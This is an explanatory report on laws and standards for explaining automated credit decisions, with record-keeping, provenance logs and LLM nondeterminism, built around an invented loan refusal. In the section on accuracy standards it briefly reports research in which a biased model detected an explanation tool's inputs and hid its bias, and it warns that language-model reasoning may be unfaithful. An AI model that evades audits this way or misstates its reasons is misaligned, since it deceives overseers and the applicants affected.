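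The draft was less demanding about what counts as a specific reason. It accepted "credit score and length of employment", which has the same weakness as "length of residence" in the federal commentary. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill made a similar point about a revised draft from October. A job applicant who learns that an employer considered "employment information" doesn't know what to investigate. If she learns that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and requires twelve, she can dispute the record, the requirement or how the employer applied it.

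Businesses had the opposite complaint. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that parts of the October draft went beyond the statute, and asked for at least twelve months to comply. The attorney general had offered only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw pointed out that this policy would not be binding later.

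On 2 December, PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported that the Department had adopted its rules. The rules expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection and set out when a company may decline a request for human review. The final wording may differ from the August draft on other points.

For a refused loan, Colorado's August draft would let the ECOA notice serve as the explanation if the lender added certain information. The Colorado Department of Law wanted applicants to be able to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the named source of each type of personal data. The draft would leave the federally required reasons unchanged. It would make a bigger difference where no ECOA notice is due, such as when a bank uses software to decide which overdue accounts go to a debt collector.

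### Laws outside the United States

Most comparable duties elsewhere are part of privacy law. Min argues in *The ADM moment* that privacy law will hold up better than AI statutes as systems become more accurate than people, because its rules on automated decisions are based on self-determination rather than accuracy. On that view, a loan applicant should be able to get an explanation even if the lender's model is nearly always right.

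| Law | Trigger | Content of the explanation | Automatic or on request | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: ECOA and Regulation B | Refusal of credit or worse terms | Specific principal reasons | Automatic, or on request if the notice offers this | Duty added in 1976 |
| California: ADMT regulations | Significant decision without qualifying human involvement | How the system processed the person's data, its output and how the business used it | General notice automatic, individual explanation on request | 1 January 2027 |
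| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Adverse outcome that ADMT materially influenced | The decision and the system's role (the August draft rules added principal reasons) | Automatic within 30 days, details of system and data on request | 1 January 2027 |
| UK: UK GDPR, Articles 15 and 22A–22C | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, and the logic involved | Information about the decision automatic, access to the logic on request | 5 February 2026 |
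| Quebec: private-sector privacy act, section 12.1 | Decision that rests exclusively on automated processing | Personal information used, reasons, principal factors and parameters | Notice of automation automatic, reasons on request | 22 September 2023 |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act, Article 34 | High-impact AI, including AI for loan screening | The result, the main criteria and an overview of training data, where technically feasible | Depends on the operator's explanation plan | 22 January 2026 |
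| China: Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | Automated decision with a major effect on a person's rights and interests | An explanation, with no specified content | On request | 1 November 2021 |
| Brazil: General Data Protection Law, Article 20 | Solely automated decision that affects a person's interests | Criteria and procedures | On request | September 2020 |
| Australia: Privacy Principles 1.7–1.9 | A program makes, or substantially and directly contributes to, a significant decision | Kinds of personal information and kinds of decisions | Automatic, in the privacy policy | 10 December 2026 |

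The United Kingdom began with the same GDPR as the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles that permit most solely automated decisions, subject to safeguards. An organisation must give people information about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. People still have the right to meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts may consider the CJEU's 2025 interpretation of that right, but they are not bound by it and could require only more general information.

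Canada has no equivalent federal right against private lenders. Its federal private-sector privacy law, PIPEDA, gives people access to their personal information but no specific right to an explanation of an automated decision. Bill C-27 would have added one, but it lapsed in January 2025. A separate federal directive requires government departments to explain many of their own automated decisions. Quebec's private-sector privacy law does include a right to an explanation. Section 12.1 of that law covers even minor decisions, but only if they were exclusively automated.

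South Korea's AI Basic Act classifies loan screening as a high-impact use and requires operators to have a plan for explaining results, but only as far as is technically feasible. A lender that cannot explain its model has a legal problem under ECOA but may have an excuse under the Korean Act. The duty may not even apply to the lender, because it falls on businesses that supply AI or AI-based services, and a bank that only uses a purchased system may not count as one. Korean loan applicants would do better to rely on Article 36-2 of the Credit Information Act, which lets them ask a financial company for the result of an automated evaluation, its main criteria and an outline of the information used.

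China's law entitles people to an explanation but doesn't specify what it must contain. It also lets them refuse a decision made solely by automated means. Brazil's law requires clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures behind a decision. A Brazilian company may withhold this information to protect commercial secrets, in which case the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. The EU has a similar procedure for trade secrets, but Brazil's audit is optional and doesn't test whether the explanation was true.

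Australia's duty covers the widest range of software and requires the least explanation. According to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*, the duty can apply to a spreadsheet with automated formulas, and to a program whose recommendation a manager merely approves. Organisations only have to publish the kinds of personal information their programs use and the kinds of decisions those programs make or contribute to. The change creates no general right to human review, and organisations generally don't have to disclose in detail how an algorithm works.

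### Reasons for one decision or a description of the system

These laws differ most in whether they require an explanation of one decision or only a general description of how an organisation makes decisions. A simple test is whether the organisation could have written the text before the applicant applied. Australian privacy policies and the advance notices in California and Colorado can be written that early, so they are general descriptions. ECOA reasons explain one decision, because the lender can write them only once it knows what counted against the applicant. The reasons Quebec requires also explain one decision, because they must be the ones that led to it.

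Brazil's "criteria and procedures" and South Korea's "main criteria" could refer either to a general description of how decisions are made or to an explanation of the individual decision. A lender could send every rejected applicant the same paragraph about income, debts and payment history and claim that it had described its criteria. The EU had the same dispute over "the logic involved" until the CJEU ruled in favour of individual explanations.

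A general description may be faithful to the system and still mislead someone about her own case, as in Górski's example of income and credit history. It is also hard to disprove a general description with a single refusal, since almost any outcome is consistent with a list of the information a lender considers. A stated reason for one refusal is much easier to disprove, at least for someone with the file and the model.

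### What the invented applicant would receive

Suppose the applicant lives in **Colorado** and the lender refuses her in January 2027. She would get a federal notice with up to about four reasons. These might be her debts relative to her income, her missed payments and her length of employment, if those factors counted most against her in the scorecard. If the lender used a credit report, the notice would also name the agency that supplied it. Under the August draft, she could look up the names, versions and developers of the systems that influenced the decision, and the named sources of her data. If her data included somebody else's missed payment, she could have it corrected, but Zweifel-Keegan notes that scores themselves cannot be corrected. To get a new decision, she would have to ask for human review, which the lender must offer only where commercially reasonable.

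In Quebec, she could ask for the personal information the lender used, the reasons for the decision, and the principal factors and parameters behind it. She could also put her case to an employee with the power to review the decision. Because she can ask for the parameters, she might get more detail than an American notice would give her, perhaps including the pass mark of 300. But the lender would reply that an officer signed the refusal, so the decision was not exclusively automated. If that is right, section 12.1 does not apply, and she has only her ordinary right to see the information the lender holds about her.

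In **Australia**, she could read the lender's privacy policy, which should state that the lender uses financial information and repayment history in programs that score applications and recommend decisions to staff. The policy would be the same for accepted and refused applicants. Separate credit-reporting rules in the Privacy Act require the lender to tell her if it refused her because of information from a credit reporting body, and to name that body. She could then get her credit file and find the payment that wasn't hers, but she still wouldn't know whether it contributed to the refusal.

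## Setting a standard of accuracy for explanations

Regulation B requires a US lender's stated reasons to describe accurately what it scored, and the CJEU requires an account of the procedure "actually applied". Neither rule specifies how to check an explanation's accuracy or what error rate is tolerable. If a lender found that 200 of the 10,000 refusal letters it sent in a year named a reason that played no part in the decision, it couldn't tell from either rule whether that 2% was acceptable. Guidance on explainability from standards bodies and financial supervisors doesn't set an error rate either, but it helps a lender decide what to measure.

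### NIST's four principles

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a set of principles for NIST, the US government's measurement agency. Their report, also known as NISTIR 8312, has no legal force. The principles are:

- explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its process
- meaningful: the people who receive the explanation can understand it
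- explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process
- knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was built for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The explanation principle alone sets no standard of quality. In the invented case, a letter that gave "insufficient savings" as the reason would satisfy that principle and be meaningful, but it would fail the explanation accuracy principle.

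Explanation accuracy is close to faithfulness, since both concern what produced the output. Phillips and colleagues separate explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which is whether the output was right. A scoring model might predict defaults very well while the lender's letters misstate how the model scored people.

NIST's term is looser in one respect, because an accurate description of the system's process is enough. NIST counts documentation and information about the data behind the system as part of that "process", so a lender could arguably meet the principle with a global explanation alone.

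The level of detail can also vary with the audience. Phillips and colleagues think a brief explanation is appropriate when people must act quickly. Their example is the US weather service's alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which leaves out why forecasters issued it. Refused loan applicants have more time, so urgency is a poor reason to send them a vague letter. Phillips and colleagues add that metrics for explanation accuracy "may not be universal or absolute".

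The knowledge limits principle addresses a failure that the other three do not cover. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird classifier that, when given a picture of an apple, should reply that it found no bird. In the loan case, the language model should report that the file contains no savings balance instead of writing a sentence about savings.

The report predates the widespread use of chatbots. According to the report, no known system in 2021 could hold a two-way conversation about its own output, with both sides asking questions. Language models now do this easily, but an applicant could question one at length without getting an accurate answer. The report's principles cover these conversations because they apply to any AI technique, but it gives no advice on how to test such conversations.

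### ISO/IEC TS 6254

In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a voluntary technical specification, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*. It describes existing methods and helps organisations choose among them.

A March 2025 ISO/IEC draft defined an explanation as a rationale or a justification expressed in an understandable way. A rationale for a single decision identifies causes that affected it. A justification is information sufficient to choose that decision, with no assumption about what actually affected the system. On these definitions, a lender that only justified its refusal would have given an explanation, but not one that satisfied the CJEU, which requires a rationale.

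The draft also defined "behavioural accuracy" as how closely the outcomes that follow from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. For example, if a lender tells applicants that it refuses people whose debts take more than 40% of their income, someone could apply that rule to 1,000 old files and count how often it gives the real result. A high count would not prove that the model uses debt, because people with heavy debts may also miss more payments, and the model might use only the missed payments. Phillips and colleagues cite research for the same point, that an explanation can mimic a model's predictions and still mislead people about the model.

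### The UK guidance

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute for AI, published *Explaining decisions made with AI* in 2020. They distinguish six types of explanation:

- rationale: the reasons for the decision
- responsibility: who developed and manages the system, and whom to ask for a human review
- data: what data the organisation used, and how
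- fairness: what it did to avoid bias
- safety and performance: how it made the system accurate, reliable and secure
- impact: how it considered the effects on individuals and society.

The list helps a lender sort its claims by the evidence needed to check them. The lender can check a statement about responsibility against staff records and a statement about data against the file, but it needs the model to check a rationale.

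The ICO's guidance is not a statutory code and sets no accuracy threshold. The ICO placed it under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. Its six types of explanation don't depend on the old Article 22, so they should remain useful, but its statements about the law need checking against the articles that replaced Article 22.

### What Article 13 makes a provider tell a deployer

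Article 13 of the AI Act is binding law, though the EU has postponed it until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. It requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Providers must also supply instructions for use, which cover:

- the system's purpose, its level of accuracy and the metrics behind that figure
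- foreseeable circumstances that could reduce its accuracy or create risks
- where applicable, the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output
- where applicable, information that helps the deployer interpret the output
- measures for human oversight
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the system's logs.

In NIST's terms, the accuracy figure in Article 13 is about decisions rather than explanations. The provider of the invented scorecard would have to state how well scores predict repayment and describe any feature that produces reasons, but Article 13 doesn't expressly require it to state how often those reasons are correct. A lender that wants this figure should ask for it in the purchase contract.

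The lender may have nobody to ask about the language model, because under Article 25 a company that uses a general-purpose AI system for a high-risk purpose can become the provider of the resulting high-risk system. A lender that used an ordinary chatbot to assess loan files might therefore have to write the instructions itself.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standards to support these duties, including one on logging, transparency and human oversight. A provider that follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The work ran late, and the Future of Privacy Forum reports that the delays contributed to the decision to postpone the high-risk rules. Without a listed standard, each provider has to judge for itself how much transparency is enough.

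### Financial supervisors and models nobody can explain

Banks have long had to manage model risk, the harm that a faulty or misused model can cause. Supervisors' guidelines on model risk rarely mention explainability but usually imply it, since an independent reviewer can hardly judge whether a model is sound without understanding it. In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) reviewed such guidelines from five countries for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements. The paper gives their own views and is not binding.

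Third-party models make the problem worse. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a UK survey in which half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because third parties had supplied it. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates says a bank must treat a third-party model it doesn't fully understand as unfit for purpose. A strict reading would rule out nearly every commercial language model. Japan's regulator is more lenient and accepts that validation may have to rely on the best available information.

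Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that post-hoc methods such as SHAP can misrepresent the model and can produce a drastically different explanation after a small change in the data. They also find no universally accepted metric for whether an explanation is correct or complete. In their view, explainability is a matter of degree, and the acceptable degree depends on the context and on who is assessing the model.

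They also warn that the reasoning a language model writes out may be unfaithful, however appealing it looks.

Their boldest suggestion is a waiver that would let a bank use a complex model that falls somewhat short of supervisors' explainability standard, if it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. The bank would have to add safeguards, such as frequent testing by third parties and an automatic mechanism that stops the model in extreme conditions. This seems reasonable for a bank's own risks, because a model that predicts defaults better reduces its losses. It is much less reasonable for refusal letters, because better predictions may help borrowers as a group but don't help an applicant who has received a false reason.

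US supervisors have recently moved away from detailed guidance. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, a 2021 handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, called for a judgement on whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin of 17 April, rescinded the handbook, along with the main interagency guidance from 2011 and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued the replacement, which is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies will not criticise a bank for departing from it.

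The guidance also excludes generative AI, including the language model in the invented case. It probably covers the scorecard, the easier of the two systems to explain, because statistical theory underlies the points even though adding them up is simple arithmetic. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) concluded that bankers would have to sort out many of their concerns about AI themselves. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) reported that in May the OCC listed "lack of explainability" among the challenges of advanced AI and noted that banks might use generative AI more for material financial decisions.

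Late in the year the agency published a framework for bank examiners that does cover generative AI, including in credit decisions. In it, OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however simple or sophisticated the technology. A basic program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The invented lender's language model belongs in a higher category than a drafting aid, because the officer relies on its draft to refuse a loan and the draft's reasons may end up in the letter.

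| Document | Binding? | Threshold for accurate explanations? | Covers reasons written by a language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST report by Phillips and colleagues | No | None | In principle, without specific advice |
| ISO/IEC specification | No | None, though the draft defines a measurable property | Includes methods that generate a rationale alongside the output |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Yes, from 2 December 2027 for credit scoring | None | Only if the model is part of a high-risk system |
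| ICO and Turing guidance | No | None | Not specifically |
| Paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues | No | None, depends on context | Yes, with a warning that they may be unfaithful |
| OCC bulletin, April 2026 | No | None | No |
| OCC examiner framework, late 2026 | Guides examiners | Relies on examiners' judgement | Covers generative AI in general |

### Which claims to test and what error to accept

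The deployer has to set its own standard. A single figure for the whole refusal letter would be a poor standard, because the letter makes several kinds of claim. For example, the invented lender might write that the applicant's debts take 45% of her income, that she missed two payments, that these were the main reasons for the refusal, and that she would have been approved if she had missed only one payment.

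The lender can check the debts and missed payments against the underlying records, and it can check the claim about one missed payment by rerunning the scorecard. These claims are either right or wrong, so the lender has no good reason to accept any error beyond a clerical slip.

Whether these were the *main* reasons is harder to determine because it depends on the comparison group, so two competent analysts could disagree without either making a mistake. The lender should choose the comparison group first, then test whether its letters follow from that choice.

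The language model picks each word partly at random, so it may give different reasons for the same file each time it runs. One correct draft is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy, and the lender has to estimate an error rate from many runs.

Günther and colleagues propose that providers attach an "explanation card" stating which inferences are safe, so that applicants don't misread correct advice. Their sample card, for a model trained on German credit data, advises a refused applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. It states that the advice holds for any larger amount, provided the applicant doesn't open a checking account. It also warns that a change of job could alter the result. A provider has to find out where its advice stops working before it can write such a card.

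The main argument for a fixed threshold, such as 99 correct letters in 100, is that the lender can't adjust it after seeing the results. Auditors could also compare lenders, and an applicant's protection wouldn't depend on which bank she had chosen. But without an agreed metric, 99% by one method may not mean the same as 99% by another. An average can also hide a cluster of errors, for instance if nearly all the false letters went to people who had recently changed jobs. Developers can also game a test. Phillips and colleagues describe research in which a biased model detected the artificial inputs that an explanation tool sends and hid its bias by responding to them differently.

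Judging accuracy by context avoids some of this. A fraud alert that an employee will check within the hour doesn't need to be explained as accurately as a loan refusal, and a supervisor can ask for more accuracy where a mistake would do more harm. But the deployer usually makes the judgement, and it saves money by setting a lower standard.

For credit refusals, a mixed approach seems best. The lender can set a fixed and very strict error limit for claims that have a right answer, and use judgement for the choice of main reasons, as long as it writes down its criteria before testing. US lenders have a further incentive to set and test such standards, because Regulation B excuses an "inadvertent error" in a notice only if the lender can show that the error was mechanical, electronic or clerical and happened despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent it. A lender that had never tested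 its letters would find that hard to show.

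## Keeping records from which a decision can be reconstructed

A lender can test the reasons in a refusal letter only if it knows what its systems did on the day of the refusal. Decision traceability is the ability to reconstruct which data, model version, rules and people produced a decision. Much of this evidence is lost unless somebody saves it, because credit agencies correct entries, providers replace models and employees rewrite instructions.

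### What to capture at the time

In the invented case, the lender would need to save the following when it makes the decision.

| Record | Why it may be impossible to recover later |
|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood | The credit agency may remove one of the two missed payments, and the file would no longer match what the scorecard used |
| Model versions | The provider may update the language model and keep the same product name |
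| Prompt version | Staff may delete an instruction, such as one to comment on savings, that explains an odd sentence in the draft |
| Settings | The lender may change the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words |
| Retrieved documents | The lending policy that the model read may have a newer edition |
| Tool calls and their results | The same database query may return something else the next day |
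| Threshold | The pass mark may move from 300, and a score of 240 means little without it |
| Output | The language model may never write the same draft again |
| Human review | Nobody will remember what the officer had on screen or changed |

Piernot and Ana Jankov write in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that companies often save the messages they exchange with an AI service without recording which model version, prompt, retrieved documents, thresholds or later processing produced a particular result.

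The human review is the easiest part to record badly. A timestamped signature shows only that the officer clicked a button. A better record would include the screen as the officer saw it, the documents they opened, and the draft before and after their edits. If the officer deleted a sentence about savings because the file contained no savings figure, the two versions would be good evidence that the officer checked the draft.

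A version number is also of little use if nobody knows what it refers to. An engineering guide to the AI Act, aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, recommends giving each dataset and each run of the model-building process its own identifier, so that an engineer can trace a model back to its training data.

### The legal minimum

The AI Act requires much less than the table lists. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system. The stated purposes don't include explaining a decision to the person it affected, so a log could meet them by showing that error rates rose in March without containing the information needed to reconstruct a particular refusal.

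The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place. Those systems must log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for credit scoring, so the provider has to work out which events are relevant.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the documents those rules already require, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. For credit scoring, these duties start on 2 December 2027. If Article 86 already applies, a lender may have to explain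 decisions for more than a year before the AI Act requires it to keep the relevant logs.

Disputes can last much longer than six months. CK, the Austrian phone customer, won her first ruling in October 2019 and was still in court in February 2025. In the United States, Regulation B requires a lender to keep a consumer's application and the information used to evaluate it for 25 months after telling the consumer the result. But the consumer has five years to sue under ECOA. A sensible lender would keep its records for at least as long as someone can challenge a refusal.

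Technical standards may eventually specify in more detail what to log. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), the draft of standard 24970, was open for voting until February 2026. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that it had reached the final draft stage. The German standards body DIN still lists its version as a project on its *Artificial intelligence* page, although that version's title already includes the year 2026.

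A European standard will build on the international one. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has sections on choosing which events to log, reassessing that choice, and protecting and storing the logs. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated on 21 October 2026, only one harmonised standard for the Act had appeared by then, on quality management. A lender designing its logs now therefore has no finished European logging standard to follow.

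### Writing the loan case as a PROV record

Logs alone don't show how one item led to another. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general model for recording those links, *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013). It builds provenance records from entities, activities and agents.

In PROV, an entity is a thing, such as a loan file or a score. The documentation of prov, a software library for such records, describes an activity as something that takes time and uses, changes or produces entities. Calculating the score is an activity. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity or entity. Named relations connect entities, activities and agents.

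PROV has several formats, and Dublin Core, an organisation that maintains standards for describing data, lists one for human readers called PROV-N. In a slightly simplified PROV-N, the invented refusal looks like this:

```
entity(creditReport, [missedPayments=2])
entity(file, [income=32000, debtPercent=45,
              monthsInJob=8, missedPayments=2])
entity(scorecard)
entity(passMark, [points=300])
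entity(prompt)
entity(score, [points=240])
entity(draft)
entity(refusal)

activity(scoring)
activity(drafting)
activity(review)

agent(creditAgency)
agent(lender)
agent(languageModel)
agent(officer)

wasAttributedTo(creditReport, creditAgency)
wasDerivedFrom(file, creditReport)

used(scoring, file)
used(scoring, scorecard)
wasAssociatedWith(scoring, lender)
wasGeneratedBy(score, scoring)

used(drafting, file)
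used(drafting, prompt)
wasAssociatedWith(drafting, languageModel)
wasGeneratedBy(draft, drafting)

used(review, score)
used(review, passMark)
used(review, draft)
wasAssociatedWith(review, officer)
wasGeneratedBy(refusal, review)
actedOnBehalfOf(officer, lender)
```

The line `used(scoring, file)` means that the scoring step used the file. In practice each name would point to a stored copy with a version and a time.

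An investigator can use even this small record to answer some questions that matter in a dispute. If one of the missed payments belongs to somebody else, the investigator can start at `creditReport` and follow the links forward to the file, the score, the draft and the refusal, all of which the error may have affected. The record has no line `used(drafting, score)`, so the language model never saw the score, and its draft can't be an account of how the scorecard reached 240. The record also has no line `used(review, file)`. In this example, the officer read the score and the draft but didn't open the file, which would weaken the lender's claim that a human took the decision.

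These conclusions depend on the record being complete. A missing line could mean that something didn't happen or that the software failed to log it, so the lender also has to know which steps its logging covers.

### From records to explanations

Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance*, used records of this kind to write explanations automatically. As part of a project called PLEAD, they worked with the ICO and built an automated loan decision scenario, with software that recorded provenance at each step. They then sorted the explanations people might need by audience and legal purpose, and built a prototype that generated them from the records. The public could try the prototype online.

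A generator like this could take the record above and write that the lender obtained the applicant's payment history from a credit agency, that she scored 240 points on a scorecard, and that an officer made the final decision. Each statement comes from an entry that someone can check, which is an advantage over asking a language model to describe the process. No entry mentions savings, so the generator would have no basis for writing about them. But the team demonstrated the method in a scenario they had built. A real lender would have to add the same recording to old software from several suppliers, which is probably harder.

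In *Decision Provenance* (2019), Singh, Cobbe and Norval focused more on systems that feed into one another. They proposed recording how data flows through the whole chain, including what went into each decision and its later effects. In the loan case, the lender might report the refusal to a fraud database, and another company might then use that entry to refuse the same person a phone contract. A record that stops at the refusal letter would leave out both the database entry and the second refusal.

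In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argued for recording the organisation's choices as well. They borrowed from administrative law, in which courts review how a public authority reached a decision. Their framework covers commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions with it and investigating it afterwards. Suppose the lender had raised its pass mark to 300 to cut losses, against the advice of its own analysts. The log of an individual refusal would contain the number 300 but not the disagreement behind it, which may be what the applicant would most want to challenge. The drawback is that the lender usually decides which meetings and objections to write down.

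All of these records describe what happened around the model. For the scorecard, that is nearly enough to explain the score, because anyone with the file and the table of points can redo the sum and see where the points came from. It isn't enough for the language model, because `used(drafting, file)` shows only that the model had the 45% debt figure available, not that the figure influenced the recommendation. The model might have recommended refusal because of the 8 months in the job and mentioned debt because refusal letters usually do.

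A log can disprove some of a language model's stated reasons, such as one that cites savings when the model was given no information about them, but it can rarely confirm one. Recording the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before its answer, adds another output to the log but does not show whether that text determined the recommendation.

### Why the same prompt can give a different answer

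One way to investigate further is to run the decision again. This works with the scorecard, which gives 240 every time for the same inputs and version, but a language model may not reproduce its original output exactly, even when the lender has saved everything in the table.

Some of the variation comes from deliberate randomness in how the model chooses words. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness by making the model always choose the most likely next word. The answers can still vary, though, because computers round numbers. If a computer adds 0.1 to 1 followed by twenty zeros and then subtracts the large number, it gets 0, because the 0.1 was lost in rounding. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A language model does billions of additions, and their order affects the result.

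The order in which the hardware adds numbers can depend on other customers' requests, because providers process requests in batches to save money and the size of the batch can change the order. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely words ranks first, and every later word depends on that choice.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the model Qwen3-235B the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero, asking about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

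Both statements are true, so the first difference was harmless. Two loan drafts might first differ in whether "the applicant's debts are high" is followed by "but" or "and", and the recommendation could depend on that word.

Other experiments found larger effects. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) changed the batch size and the number and type of processors while the model always chose the most likely word. One reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9%, and its answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) tested five models on financial tasks. Two small models repeated their answers exactly at temperature zero, while a much larger one was only 12.5% consistent. That figure comes from few runs and has an uncertainty range of 3.5% to 36%, so it is better evidence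 that the problem exists in finance than of how common it is.

Engineers can fix the rounding problem. He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new calculations were slower. In a test on a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. A lender that runs an open-weight model on its own machines could accept that delay. A lender that buys access to a hosted model depends on what the provider offers, and can't replay a decision once the provider has retired the version it used.

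For most lenders, the saved draft is the only reliable evidence of what the officer read. Rerunning the model can produce a different draft even if the saved one is genuine, and getting the same draft doesn't explain why the model wrote it. Replays are more useful in large numbers. If the lender ran the applicant's file 100 times and the model recommended refusal in 98 runs, chance probably had little to do with the recommendation. If it recommended refusal in only 55, chance may have had a lot to do with it, and the reasons in the one draft the officer saw deserve much less weight. Counterfactual tests also need repeated runs. If the lender removes one missed payment and the recommendation changes in a single run, that proves little, because it might have changed anyway.

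### Agents that act over many steps

Suppose the lender replaced its language model with an AI agent, here meaning a language model that carries out a series of steps with tools such as search engines and databases. (PROV's "agent" is broader and includes people.) The AI agent might request the credit report, have a second model summarise the bank statements, look up the applicant's employer and then write the recommendation.

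If the second model's summary left out a bonus payment, the recommendation could be wrong even if every later step was sensible. A log with only the original file and the final draft would not show the omission. The lender has to keep each intermediate result as the agent received it, including the web page about the employer, which may change within a week.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) calls the full chain a decision–action lineage. It runs from the source data through retrieval, inference, recommendation and decision to the action and its effects, with one entry for every handoff between agents. The handoffs matter because an agent may pass on a task without an important condition. For example, the officer might have asked for a recommendation "unless the credit report is disputed", but the second agent might have received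 only the request.

These logs also leave out the part people played. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual entries, such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors, are not enough to satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. The paper may read more into Article 12 than the wording supports, since the article mentions neither delegation nor roles, but it seems right about what an investigator needs. If the agent flagged the employer as unverified and the officer never saw the flag, a list of tool calls won't show who should have acted on it.

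### Decisions that cross several companies

The invented lender might buy its scorecard from one company and its loan software from another, which rents a language model from a third and computing power from a fourth. In most cases, the applicant can demand an explanation only from the lender, which may hold very little of the evidence. Piernot and Jankov point out that a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn because someone along the chain updated it. Without change logs, the lender can't tell which configuration produced the refusal. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call the limit of what one company can see along such a chain the "accountability horizon".

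Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act cover only logs under the provider's or deployer's own control. A lender that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a loan assessor may itself become the provider of the high-risk system, but the logs on the chatbot company's servers remain outside its control. Neither article clearly requires anyone to keep those logs.

The lender therefore has to secure access to the evidence by contract before it needs it. It can ask suppliers to name the exact model version in every response, announce updates in advance, keep their own logs for an agreed time and hand them over in a dispute. All the companies should also use the same case number for requests about the same application. Otherwise the lender could obtain three complete logs and still not know which entries belong to this applicant.

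### Altered logs

A lender in a dispute has a motive to edit the log that could prove it wrong, and it usually controls that log. Engineers make such edits detectable with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of data. Changing a single digit in the data gives a completely different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone later changes the score in entry 500 from 240 to 290, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. Correcting entry 501 creates the same mismatch with entry 502, and so on to the end of the log.

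A lender could still rebuild the whole chain from entry 500 onwards. If it sends the latest fingerprint every day to an outside party who keeps it, such as an auditor, a rebuilt chain would not match the auditor's copy. These measures don't ensure that the entries were accurate when logged, so if the software logged the wrong prompt, the chain will preserve that error.

### The conflict with data minimisation

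Under the GDPR, an organisation may hold only the personal data it needs for its purpose, and only for as long as it needs it. A complete log of the loan case would contain bank statements, the names of people who paid the applicant, and perhaps somebody else's missed payment. Keeping all this for longer helps the lender explain the refusal, but it also increases the harm a data breach could do.

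A reasonable compromise is to keep the evidence for as long as someone could challenge the decision, store names separately, and let only a few people open the full record. Deleting everything early is a poor alternative because it mostly protects the lender. The GDPR also lets organisations refuse to erase data they need for legal claims.

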